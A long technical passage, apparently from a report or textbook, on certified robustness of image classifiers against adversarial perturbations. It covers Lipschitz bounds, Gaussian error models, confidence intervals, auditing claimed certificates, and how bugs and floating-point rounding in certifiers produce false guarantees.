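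The encoder can satisfy the penalty by shrinking all its features, and the classifier that follows can undo the shrinking with larger weights, so L alone does not show whether the penalty improved the ratio. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label, gives a better indication because it measures distances between images. On MNIST, the penalty raised the average perturbation from 1.57 to 2.93 for GLVQ and from 0.91 to 1.79 for both other classifiers, so it did much more than rescale the features. On CIFAR-10, the average for GLVQ was 0.194 with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, it rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between splits.

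The encoders did not meet the target, so none of these results is a certified radius. For several values of λ, Khan and colleagues counted the sampled pairs that the encoder stretched by more than 0.032.

| Dataset | Pairs over the target, λ = 10 | Average stretch, λ = 10 | Pairs over the target, λ = 100 | Clean accuracy, λ = 1 → 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 0.028 | 4% | 98.5% → 98.1% |
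| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.081 | 40% | 78.1% → 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 55% | 0.041 | 13% | 76.4% → 30.7% |

A stronger penalty reduced the violations but never removed them, and on photographs it ruined the accuracy first.

An encoder with no violations on sampled pairs could still have an L far above the target, because random perturbations rarely point in the direction that the encoder stretches most. For a linear encoder from d inputs to n features, L is at least √(d/n) times the average stretch in random directions. This factor is 7 for the 784 pixels and 16 features used for MNIST, so an average stretch of 0.028 would mean an L of at least 0.20, six times the target. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 0.56, more than 17 times the target. These figures are only a guide because the real encoders are not linear, but they suggest that dividing a margin by 0.032 would overstate the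 guaranteed radius by a large factor.

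## How to bound the error rate over a whole population of inputs

A certified radius covers a single input. To predict how often a classifier will fail in use, we also need to know how the inputs are spread around their class centres. In the simplest model, the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution around the centre, with standard deviation σ in every direction. Here σ measures the variation among inputs of the same class, not noise added to one input.

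### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose two equally likely classes have centres a distance Δ apart, and there is no encoder. Let t be the distance from an input to the boundary, counted as negative if the input is on the wrong side. The boundary is halfway between the centres, so t has mean Δ/2. As with Gaussian noise, its standard deviation is σ in any number of dimensions. The nearest-centre rule makes a mistake when t is negative, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can cause one whenever t is below ε. The error rates are therefore

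$$\Pr[\text{error}]=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right),\qquad \Pr[\text{error under attack}]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\Delta/2}{\sigma}\right).$$

With Δ = 6 and σ = 1.5, they come to:

| Attack size ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.3% | 9.1% | 25.2% | 50% |

The distance formula is exact for this rule, so the rule's certified robust accuracy at ε = 1 is the remaining 90.9 percent. By contrast, a push of length 3 in a random direction in 784 dimensions raises the error rate only from 2.28 to 2.30 percent.

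*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that no classifier can do better against the attack than the nearest-centre rule while ε is below Δ/2. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives a short argument. The attacker can shift every input by ε straight toward the other class's centre. This leaves two Gaussian classes whose centres are Δ − 2ε apart, and the formula above gives the lowest possible error rate for them. Once ε reaches Δ/2, the attacker can make the classes identical, and the best option is to give every input the same label and be wrong half the time. The nearest-centre rule does worse at ε = 4, failing on 75 percent of inputs.

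Linear rules remain optimal when the classes share a covariance of any shape and the attacker uses another norm, according to *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). But the choice of norm can greatly affect the error. Dan and colleagues compare two pairs of classes with σ = 1 and centres 12 apart, so both pairs have the same tiny clean error. In one pair the centres differ equally on every coordinate, and in the other they differ on only one. With 784 coordinates, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.21 makes the classes in the first pair impossible to tell apart, while the error for the second pair stays at about four in a billion.

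### When the centres are estimates

In practice the centres are averages of training inputs. The certified radius still holds because the distance formula uses the same centres as the deployed rule, but accuracy may fall because the boundary is no longer in the best place.

Suppose the midpoint between the classes is known, and n training inputs determine the direction from one centre to the other. If the estimated direction is at an angle θ to the true one, the error under attack becomes

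$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-(\Delta/2)\cos\theta}{\sigma}\right).$$

Sampling error adds a random vector of length about σ√(d/n) to the estimate of each centre, almost all of it perpendicular to the true direction. With Δ = 6, σ = 1.5 and d = 784, the typical results are:

| Training inputs | Clean error | Error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.3% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 9.4% |
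| Exact centres | 2.3% | 9.1% |

Putting the estimated centre gap into the error formula greatly understates the error rate. With 100 training inputs, sampling error increases the gap from 6 to about 10.3, so the formula gives an error rate of 0.03 percent when the true rate is 12.3 percent.

Dan and colleagues proved that, with a suitable estimator, the excess over the best possible error shrinks in proportion to d/n, and that no method can do essentially better. The excess is also larger under attack, and in the table it is two to three times as large at ε = 1 as for clean inputs.

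### Why robust accuracy can need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a case where a single training input is enough for clean accuracy but far too little for robustness. The class centres are at μ and −μ, where μ has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The spread σ is a small constant times d^{1/4}, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit).

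A linear classifier can use one labelled input as its weight vector w and still misclassify at most 1 percent of new inputs. Each coordinate of w is mostly noise, of size about σ, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up d coordinates. An ℓ∞ attacker prevents this cancellation by choosing the sign of each change according to the sign of that coordinate of w, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. With one training input, this reduction is roughly εσd and a typical score is about d, so the attack works once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging n training inputs cuts the noise in each coordinate to σ/√n, so resisting an attack of size ε takes about ε²σ² inputs, which is proportional to ε²√d when σ is proportional to d^(1/4).

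Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many inputs are enough for a robust error of 1 percent, for ε up to ¼. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d inputs, every learning method has an average robust error close to 50 percent. For a fixed ε, training on images with 100 times as many pixels therefore takes about ten times as many examples. The theorems don't specify the constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many images a real dataset needs.

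The result also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one training input is again enough. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images fitted its training set even under attack, but correctly classified only 47 percent of attacked test images, compared with about 87 percent of clean ones.

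Extra distance between the classes can stop the robust error from depending on the dimension d. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied classes that a linear rule can separate without error even under attack. For some of these, any learning method trained on n examples has a robust error at least proportional to d/n, while the clean error can fall as 1/n. If the classes are farther apart than the attack requires, by a margin γ, a suitable method achieves a robust error proportional to 1/(γ²n) in any dimension. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, warns against generalising from such models, because most have a simple rule that is nearly optimal.

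### Confidence intervals for certified accuracy

Real classes are not exactly Gaussian, so the usual approach is to measure certified robust accuracy on a test set. Suppose a classifier gets k of N test inputs right with a certified radius of at least ε. Then k/N estimates p, the certified robust accuracy over the whole population. If the test inputs are drawn independently from that population and were not used to train or tune the classifier, k follows a binomial distribution.

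The Clopper–Pearson method turns k into an interval for p. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5 percent, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. The interval contains the true p at least 95 percent of the time. The limits have no closed formula, as *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) notes, but standard software computes them. For a measured share of 60 percent, they are:

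| Test inputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 49.7% to 69.7% |
| 500 | 55.6% to 64.3% |
| 10,000 | 59.0% to 61.0% |

The middle row matters because researchers often test slow methods on small samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports results for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 ImageNet images, each of which took 110 seconds to certify.

Papers often plot certified robust accuracy at many radii, but separate 95 percent intervals at each radius don't give 95 percent confidence in the whole curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that covers every radius at once. Its half-width is √(ln(2/α)/2N), where α is the allowed chance that the band misses any part of the curve. For N = 10,000 inputs and α = 0.05, this is 1.4 percentage points, slightly wider than the interval for a single radius.

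Randomized smoothing adds another source of error, because each certificate has a small chance of being false. At the usual 0.1 percent per image, 10,000 images would produce at most about ten false certificates on average, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. Subtracting 20 from k to allow for these lowers the certified accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The same Clopper–Pearson method sets the lower limit on the vote share for each image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduces a sharper version and a procedure that stops sampling as soon as there are enough votes.

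### Fitting Gaussians to a network's features

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, apply the Gaussian model to photographs. They start with FARE-4, a pretrained image encoder, and train extra layers on top of it that make the features of each class roughly round and Gaussian. They then fit a mean μ_k, a covariance matrix Σ_k and a class share π_k to the features of each class, and pick the class with the highest score

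$$s_k(z)=-(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)-\ln\det\Sigma_k+2\ln\pi_k .$$

Statisticians call this rule quadratic discriminant analysis. Because each class has its own shape, the boundaries can curve. Let y be the predicted class and g the score margin. The certified radius in feature space is

$$R(z)=\frac{g}{c+\sqrt{c^2+\lambda g}} .$$

Here c is the largest length of Σ_y⁻¹(z − μ_y) − Σ_j⁻¹(z − μ_j) over the other classes j, and it limits the slope of the lead. λ is the size of the most negative eigenvalue among the matrices Σ_j⁻¹ − Σ_y⁻¹, or zero if none is negative, and it limits how sharply the lead can curve downward. A move of length r reduces the lead by at most 2cr + λr², and setting this equal to g gives the formula.

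For example, take two equally common classes on a line, one with centre 0 and variance 1, the other with centre 6 and variance 4. At z = 0, g is 10.39, c is 1.5 and λ is 0.75, so the radius is 2.22. This is the exact distance to the boundary, which is closer to 0 than the midpoint at 3 is, because the second class is wider.

With two equally common classes and the same round covariance, the formula reduces to the exact distance b_j(z). With more classes it can underestimate the distance, because it combines the smallest lead with the steepest slope even if they belong to different rivals. For the point (1, 1) in the earlier three-class example, it gives 24/(2 × 8) = 1.5 instead of 2.00. Applying the formula to each rival separately and keeping the smallest result gives 2.00.

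Emmanouilidis and colleagues get a radius for the image by dividing by L, a Lipschitz constant for the encoder near that image. Their printed theorem multiplies only the square root in the denominator by L, but the proof requires multiplying the whole denominator. With λ = 0 and L = 4, the printed version gives a radius that is 60 percent too large.

The table compares their reported certified robust accuracy with the best results they list for earlier methods. Some of these methods use a diffusion model to remove noise from the image before classifying it.

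| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Emmanouilidis and colleagues | Best earlier, no diffusion model | Best earlier, with diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 45.7% | 45.0% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 31.1% | 30.4% | 42.2% |

Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 90.1 percent. On ImageNet, the method took 2.7 minutes per image, about a tenth of the time the diffusion methods took but only slightly less than the 3.0 minutes for ordinary randomized smoothing. If the ImageNet figures came from samples of about 500 images, the leads of 0.7 points would be well within sampling error.

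### Do the reported figures count as certified?

The large gain at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 depends on L, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate with CLEVER, a sampling method that can return a value below the true constant. The reported figures are therefore estimates of certified robust accuracy. If CLEVER returned half the true constant for every image, each claimed radius would be twice as large as it should be. Certified robust accuracy at radius 0.5 would then be 40.5 percent, the figure now reported at radius 1.0, instead of 78.2 percent.

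The certificate for the quadratic rule itself looks sound. On artificial data drawn from Gaussian classes, with no encoder, the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under a PGD attack. The certificate also holds for whatever means and covariances the deployed rule uses, even if they are poor estimates. Emmanouilidis and colleagues give a sample size for bringing the estimated radius within a chosen error η of the radius for the true Gaussians, but their main text and proof are inconsistent. In the main text, the sample size grows as (d/η)^{1/4}, where d is the number of features, while the error bound in the proof implies d/η⁴. For 128 features and η = 0.1, ignoring constants, these formulas give about 6 and 1.3 million samples.

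Their main theorem concerns features that are only approximately Gaussian. It measures the mismatch with the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true density of the features and the fitted one. The paper calls its limit on this divergence ε, but κ avoids confusion with the attack size. If P is the true distribution and Q the fitted one, the theorem states that

$$\text{certified accuracy under }P\;\ge\;\text{certified accuracy under }Q-\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

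The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the probabilities P and Q assign to any set differ by at most √(κ/2). It applies the inequality to the set of features that have a certificate. This set is defined without labels, so it includes features whose predictions are stable but wrong. The same argument would cover certified accuracy if κ bounded the divergence between the joint distributions of features and labels.

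The penalty is small only if the fit is extremely good. It is already 10 percentage points at κ = 0.02, and at κ = 2 the theorem guarantees nothing. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report no value for κ. They do report that every class passed Mardia's test, which checks whether the skewness and tail weight look Gaussian, but passing this test puts no upper limit on the KL divergence.

Even if the features were exactly Gaussian, estimating their parameters would cause a large penalty. With 128 features, each class has 8,384 means, variances and covariances to fit. In a standard large-sample approximation, the average KL divergence is the number of fitted values divided by twice the number of samples. With the 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10, κ would be about 0.84 and the penalty about 65 percentage points.

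A labelled test set makes the penalty unnecessary, because the certificate for each image doesn't depend on how well the Gaussians fit. With a proved value of L, the fraction of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that are certified would estimate the fraction for the whole population to within about one percentage point.

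## How to check a claimed guarantee

A claimed radius can be wrong even when the theorem behind it is right. The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Read the statement | The radius uses the wrong norm or units | The radius shrinks after conversion |
| Trace the constant | L is only an estimate, or holds only in part of the region | The encoder stretches some pair of inputs by more than L |
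| Attack the model | Any mistake that makes a radius too large | The label changes inside the radius |
| Examine the arithmetic | Bugs and rounding errors | A calculation that accounts for rounding gives a smaller radius |

### The statement

For any perturbation of d numbers, the two common norms satisfy

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty .$$

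An attacker who can change each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2.8, since √784 × 0.1 = 28 × 0.1. If every pixel changes by the same amount, an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 covers a change of only 0.3/28 ≈ 0.0107 per pixel, less than three steps on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, because the whole perturbation can be in one pixel.

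*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares a method for ℓ2 radii with ERAN, a verification program for ℓ∞ radii. It converts each ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius by dividing by √d, where d is the input dimension. The converted set of perturbations lies inside the original one, so ERAN's percentages describe a weaker guarantee.

The units of a certified radius can matter as much as the norm. Many networks first normalise each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in normalised units guarantees a radius of only 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 in raw pixel values. The safe conversion uses the smallest standard deviation because an attacker can put the whole perturbation into that channel. Khan and colleagues avoid the problem in their attacks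 by converting each image back to raw pixel values, applying the perturbation and its limit there, and normalising the result.

A claim about random noise does not cover worst-case perturbations, and an average certified radius does not show how large the radius is for each input. An average of 0.5 can mean that half the inputs have a certified radius of 1 and the rest have no guarantee.

An image can be certified even if its label is wrong, because certification shows only that the label is stable. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 46.1 percent of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.141. Certified robust accuracy, which counts only the certified images with correct labels, was 36.0 percent.

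### The constant

The next step is to check for a proof of the value of L. Power iteration and CLEVER can both underestimate L, so neither is enough for a certificate.

Testing can refute a claimed upper bound on L but can't prove it. For any two inputs, the distance between their features divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound on L. If the claimed bound is 4 and an attack of length 0.2 moves the features by 1.1, the ratio is 5.5 and the claim is false, even if the label did not change. Attacks make better test pairs than random noise, which rarely points in the steepest direction.

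If L is a local constant, the certified radius must not extend past the region where L holds, even when b/L is larger. The distance between sampled pairs also matters. Khan and colleagues sample MNIST pairs using noise with σ = 0.1, so the two images are typically 2.8 apart. Such pairs can miss a place where the features change steeply over a much shorter distance.

### Attacks as tests of a certificate

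If an attack changes the label inside the certified radius, the certificate for that input is false. For a deterministic method, one such case means the proof, the constant or the program contains a mistake, so the other certificates are suspect too. Randomized smoothing allows a small share of false certificates. The attack should try to change the predicted label, whether or not it is correct, because the certificate covers only whether the prediction changes. The auditor also has to measure the perturbation accurately. Murray ran attacks at a radius one part in 100,000 below the limit, so that rounding would not push the results outside it, and then computed each distance exactly.

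A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides networks trained to contain known label-changing perturbations that strong attacks miss. Of its 26 networks, 22 have at least seven of these hidden counterexamples, which tend to lie very close to the decision boundary. The networks are a good test for verification programs because any certificate issued for an input with a known counterexample must be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a set in which every problem had a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) added a residual network to the benchmark.

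Attacks also show how loose a certificate might be. If the certified radius is 0.3 and the smallest successful perturbation has length 0.45, the ratio of length to radius is 1.5, so a better proof could enlarge the radius by at most half. A ratio below 1 refutes the certificate, because the attack succeeded within the certified radius. For Tsuzuku and colleagues' small network, training for a larger guarantee cut the ratio of the median length to the median radius from about 80 to 1.7.

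At a fixed radius, the same comparison uses shares of the test set. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.7 percent of the images, and their attacks left 1.7 percent undecided. On CIFAR-10, Murray certified 46.1 percent of the images and changed the label of 33.4 percent with attacks, which leaves 20.5 percent undecided. Murray takes this as a sign that the global Lipschitz constant is loose. A better attack might succeed on some of these images, since the stronger of the two attacks already succeeded on 194 images that the weaker one missed.

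A badly chosen loss can make an attack fail on a fragile model. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes no label and adds no robustness, but it widens the gaps between scores. Once the top score leads every other by more than about 104, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero. The cross-entropy loss then has a slope of exactly zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. Attacking the difference between two scores avoids this, because rescaling does not change the direction in which that difference rises fastest. An irrelevant term in the loss can also misdirect an attack, as Khan and colleagues found when they accidentally included their Lipschitz penalty.

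An auditor can check whether an attack works by steadily raising its limit on perturbation size. Once the limit is large enough to turn any image into one from another class, a working attack should bring accuracy to zero. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is faulty.

### Faults in a published certifier

Tobler and colleagues examined the program that Klas Leino and colleagues had released for GloRo networks and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

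The most dramatic error involved power iteration, which repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. When the weights were very small, this added amount was larger than the length, so the vector shrank at every step and the estimate of L became too small.

To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST classifier with ordinary training and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network's behaviour and its true L stayed essentially the same, but the program now reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42 percent at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, out of 10,000 test images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2 percent. The same rescaling is a useful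 test of any certifier based on the product of the layers' constants, since the radii should not change.

Another fault made the program certify an input at any radius when all its classes had the same score. Such an input is on the decision boundary, so its radius is zero. When the program compared the winning class with the highest-scoring alternative, it excluded every class tied with the winner, so a complete tie left nothing to compare. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, by searching for images that made all the scores zero.

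The remaining fault came from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower limit of 32-bit arithmetic, the program calculated a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every input at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the stated radius gets a different label. The program calculates with exact fractions and uses Gram iteration instead of power iteration. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

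On normally trained networks, the two programs certified almost the same share of images. On MNIST, the new one certified 95.74 percent and the old one 95.76 percent, and on CIFAR-10 the difference was 0.3 percentage points. Ordinary benchmark results would therefore not have revealed the faults.

### Rounding in the certifier

Even a correct formula can give a radius that is slightly too large if the computer rounds the result upward. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this error. The attack starts with a perturbation the size of the certified radius, pointing straight toward the boundary, then tries many neighbouring values that differ only in their last digits.

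The attack succeeded more than 50 percent of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 23 percent on a linear SVM for MNIST, although the formula for a linear classifier's radius is exact. In these tests, the perturbation's length was also measured with ordinary rounded arithmetic. With a strict upper limit on the length, success rates were lower but still above zero.

Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably correct the error, because the error depends on the number of features and calculations. Jin and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed even when 0.1 is subtracted from the radius. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit that enclose the exact value. The lower limit on the radius is then safe to report.

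### Rounding in the network

Tobler and colleagues' proof assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, but deployed networks round. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.031 and then subtracting it gives 0, while doing the same to 0.032 gives 0.0625. Rounding can therefore make the output jump between two almost identical inputs, so no Lipschitz constant applies to the network as the computer runs it.

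Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, but their slack does not always absorb these errors. Murray found false certificates for all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates had tiny radii, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the standard radii, limited to images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, found no false certificates.

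An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing and leaves L the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still had 98.33 percent accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

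Murray's corrected check subtracts two limits on the rounding error. Let ĝ_j(x) be the predicted class's lead over class j as the computer calculates it, and L_j the Lipschitz constant of the exact lead. The check requires

$$\hat g_j(x)-L_j\varepsilon-E_{\text{input}}-E_{\text{ball}}>0$$

for every other class j. E_input limits the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E_ball limits it at any input within ε. The calculated lead at x can exceed the exact lead by at most E_input. The exact lead can fall by at most L_jε when the input moves, and rounding at the new input can remove at most another E_ball. If the calculated lead is 1.0, L_jε is 0.8 and each rounding limit is 0.05, then 0.1 remains and the input passes. If each limit is 0.12, the input fails, although the uncorrected check would certify it.

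The limits on rounding error build up layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm. It also adds new error, which grows with the size of its input and the number of terms in each sum. These limits assume that no number becomes too large for the number format, so the method also checks for that.

The table shows certified robust accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS contains particle-collision measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters. The HIGGS radius is in standardised units, so one feature can change by a tenth of a standard deviation if the others stay fixed. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured errors and feature sizes to tighten the limits.

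| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | With rounding limits | With limits tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

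The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are long relative to the radius. The rounding limits grow with the length of the whole input, whereas L_jε grows only with the radius. The largest input length the check allows for is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding limits for CIFAR-10 were slightly larger than L_jε. Network size does not explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost less than one point.

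The corrected check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii. On the tested networks, the correction removed no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but removed all of them in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray also sped up the calculation of L by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proved limit on its rounding error. This cut the time for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds.

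A proof checker has verified Murray's theorems, but not the Python program that applies them. The theorems also assume standard rounding. Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero, and some specialised chips round differently, so an auditor needs to know what software and hardware the deployed network will run on.

### A worked audit

Suppose a supplier claims that a CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 62 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. The classifier has one centre per class and an encoder with L = 2. The supplier also says that all attacks within the certified radii failed. For one test image, the boundary distance is 0.8, so the supplier gives a radius of 0.8/2 = 0.4.

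The claim specifies the norm, concerns worst-case perturbations and counts only correctly classified images, but gives no units. The supplier's code shows that the encoder receives images normalised with the standard deviations from the earlier example (0.25, 0.24 and 0.26), so the radius of 0.4 is in normalised units. In raw pixel units, using the smallest standard deviation, it is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096.

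The supplier computed the constant using Gram iteration for every layer, and the resulting bound holds for all inputs to the encoder, but it doesn't include the normalisation step. From raw pixels to features, the constant is 2/0.24 = 8.33, which again gives a radius of 0.8/8.33 = 0.096.

The auditor then attacks the image in raw pixels and changes its label with a perturbation of length 0.18. This refutes the claimed radius of 0.4 if that radius is measured in raw pixels. It is consistent with the corrected radius, which understates the true radius by a factor of at most 1.9. The supplier's attacks missed this perturbation because they also used normalised units, in which its length is at least 0.18/0.26 = 0.69.

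The arithmetic passes because the classifier runs in 64-bit precision, which keeps rounding errors far too small to affect the result. The only fault is in the units, but it considerably weakens the claim. The supplier counted every correctly classified image with a boundary distance of at least 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. In raw pixels, the 62 percent figure therefore applies at a radius of 0.5/8.33 = 0.06. To claim a radius of 0.25, the supplier would have to count only images with a boundary distance of at least 2.08.

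## What limits the guarantees for deep networks

Two inputs with different predicted labels limit each other's certified radii. If the inputs x and x′ are a distance D apart, then

$$R(x)+R(x')\;\le\;D .$$

If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between them. Otherwise, some point on the line between the inputs would lie inside both certified balls, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. This limit holds in any norm and for every valid certificate, so neither better training nor a tighter proof can remove it.

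The earlier limit on what a wider centre gap can achieve is a special case. If the features of both images lie at their class centres, each image has a certified radius of at least Δ/(2L), where Δ is the smallest gap between any two centres. This means Δ/L can't exceed D, the distance between the images. If the images are 1.5 apart, an encoder that puts the centres 6 apart must have an L of at least 4. Their radii can then be 0.75 each, or one can be larger and the other smaller.

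### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives each dataset's smallest such distance in the ℓ∞ norm. Half that distance is the largest radius within which a classifier can be correct around both images in the closest pair. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the ImageNet classes.

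| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Half the distance between classes exceeds the usual attack size on every dataset, though only by a factor of 1.5 on SVHN. This excludes three duplicated or very noisy images out of 73,257 in SVHN and a few similar cases in Restricted ImageNet. Test images were slightly farther from training images of other classes than training images of different classes were from each other.

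Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust to perturbations shorter than r. It assigns each input to the nearest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest possible member. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation shorter than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the label stays correct.

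This classifier requires every image that could belong to each class, including images that nobody has taken. With only a training set, the closest substitute is to compare a new image with the training examples, which works badly on photographs. The raw-pixel classifier that Voráček and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 classified only 49.2 percent of clean images correctly. Separation guarantees that a new photograph of a cat is some distance from every photograph of a dog, but not that it is close to any photograph of a cat in the training set.

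Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle, and that networks fail to achieve both because of current training methods. In their experiments, the methods that produced the most robust networks also produced large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods.

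### A robust classifier can exist and still be unlearnable

Poor robustness may come from the available data rather than the training method. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no learning method can find a robust one from the available data.

In one example, each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each −1 or +1 at random, and a fixed table assigns a label of −1 or +1 to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny positive number. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate classifies every clean input correctly, but a tiny perturbation can change its answer. A classifier that rounds each of the other coordinates to −1 or +1 and looks up the combination in the table is also correct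 on every clean input, and it stays correct under any perturbation shorter than 1.

An attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a tiny perturbation, so a robust classifier needs the table. If the table is random, the training examples reveal the labels only for the combinations they contain, and the learner has to guess the rest. With n training examples, the average error under this attack is at least

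$$\frac12-\frac{n}{2^{d}} .$$

For 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, 23 coordinates are enough to keep the average robust accuracy below 51 percent, because the table then has about 4.2 million entries and the examples cover at most 1.2 percent of them.

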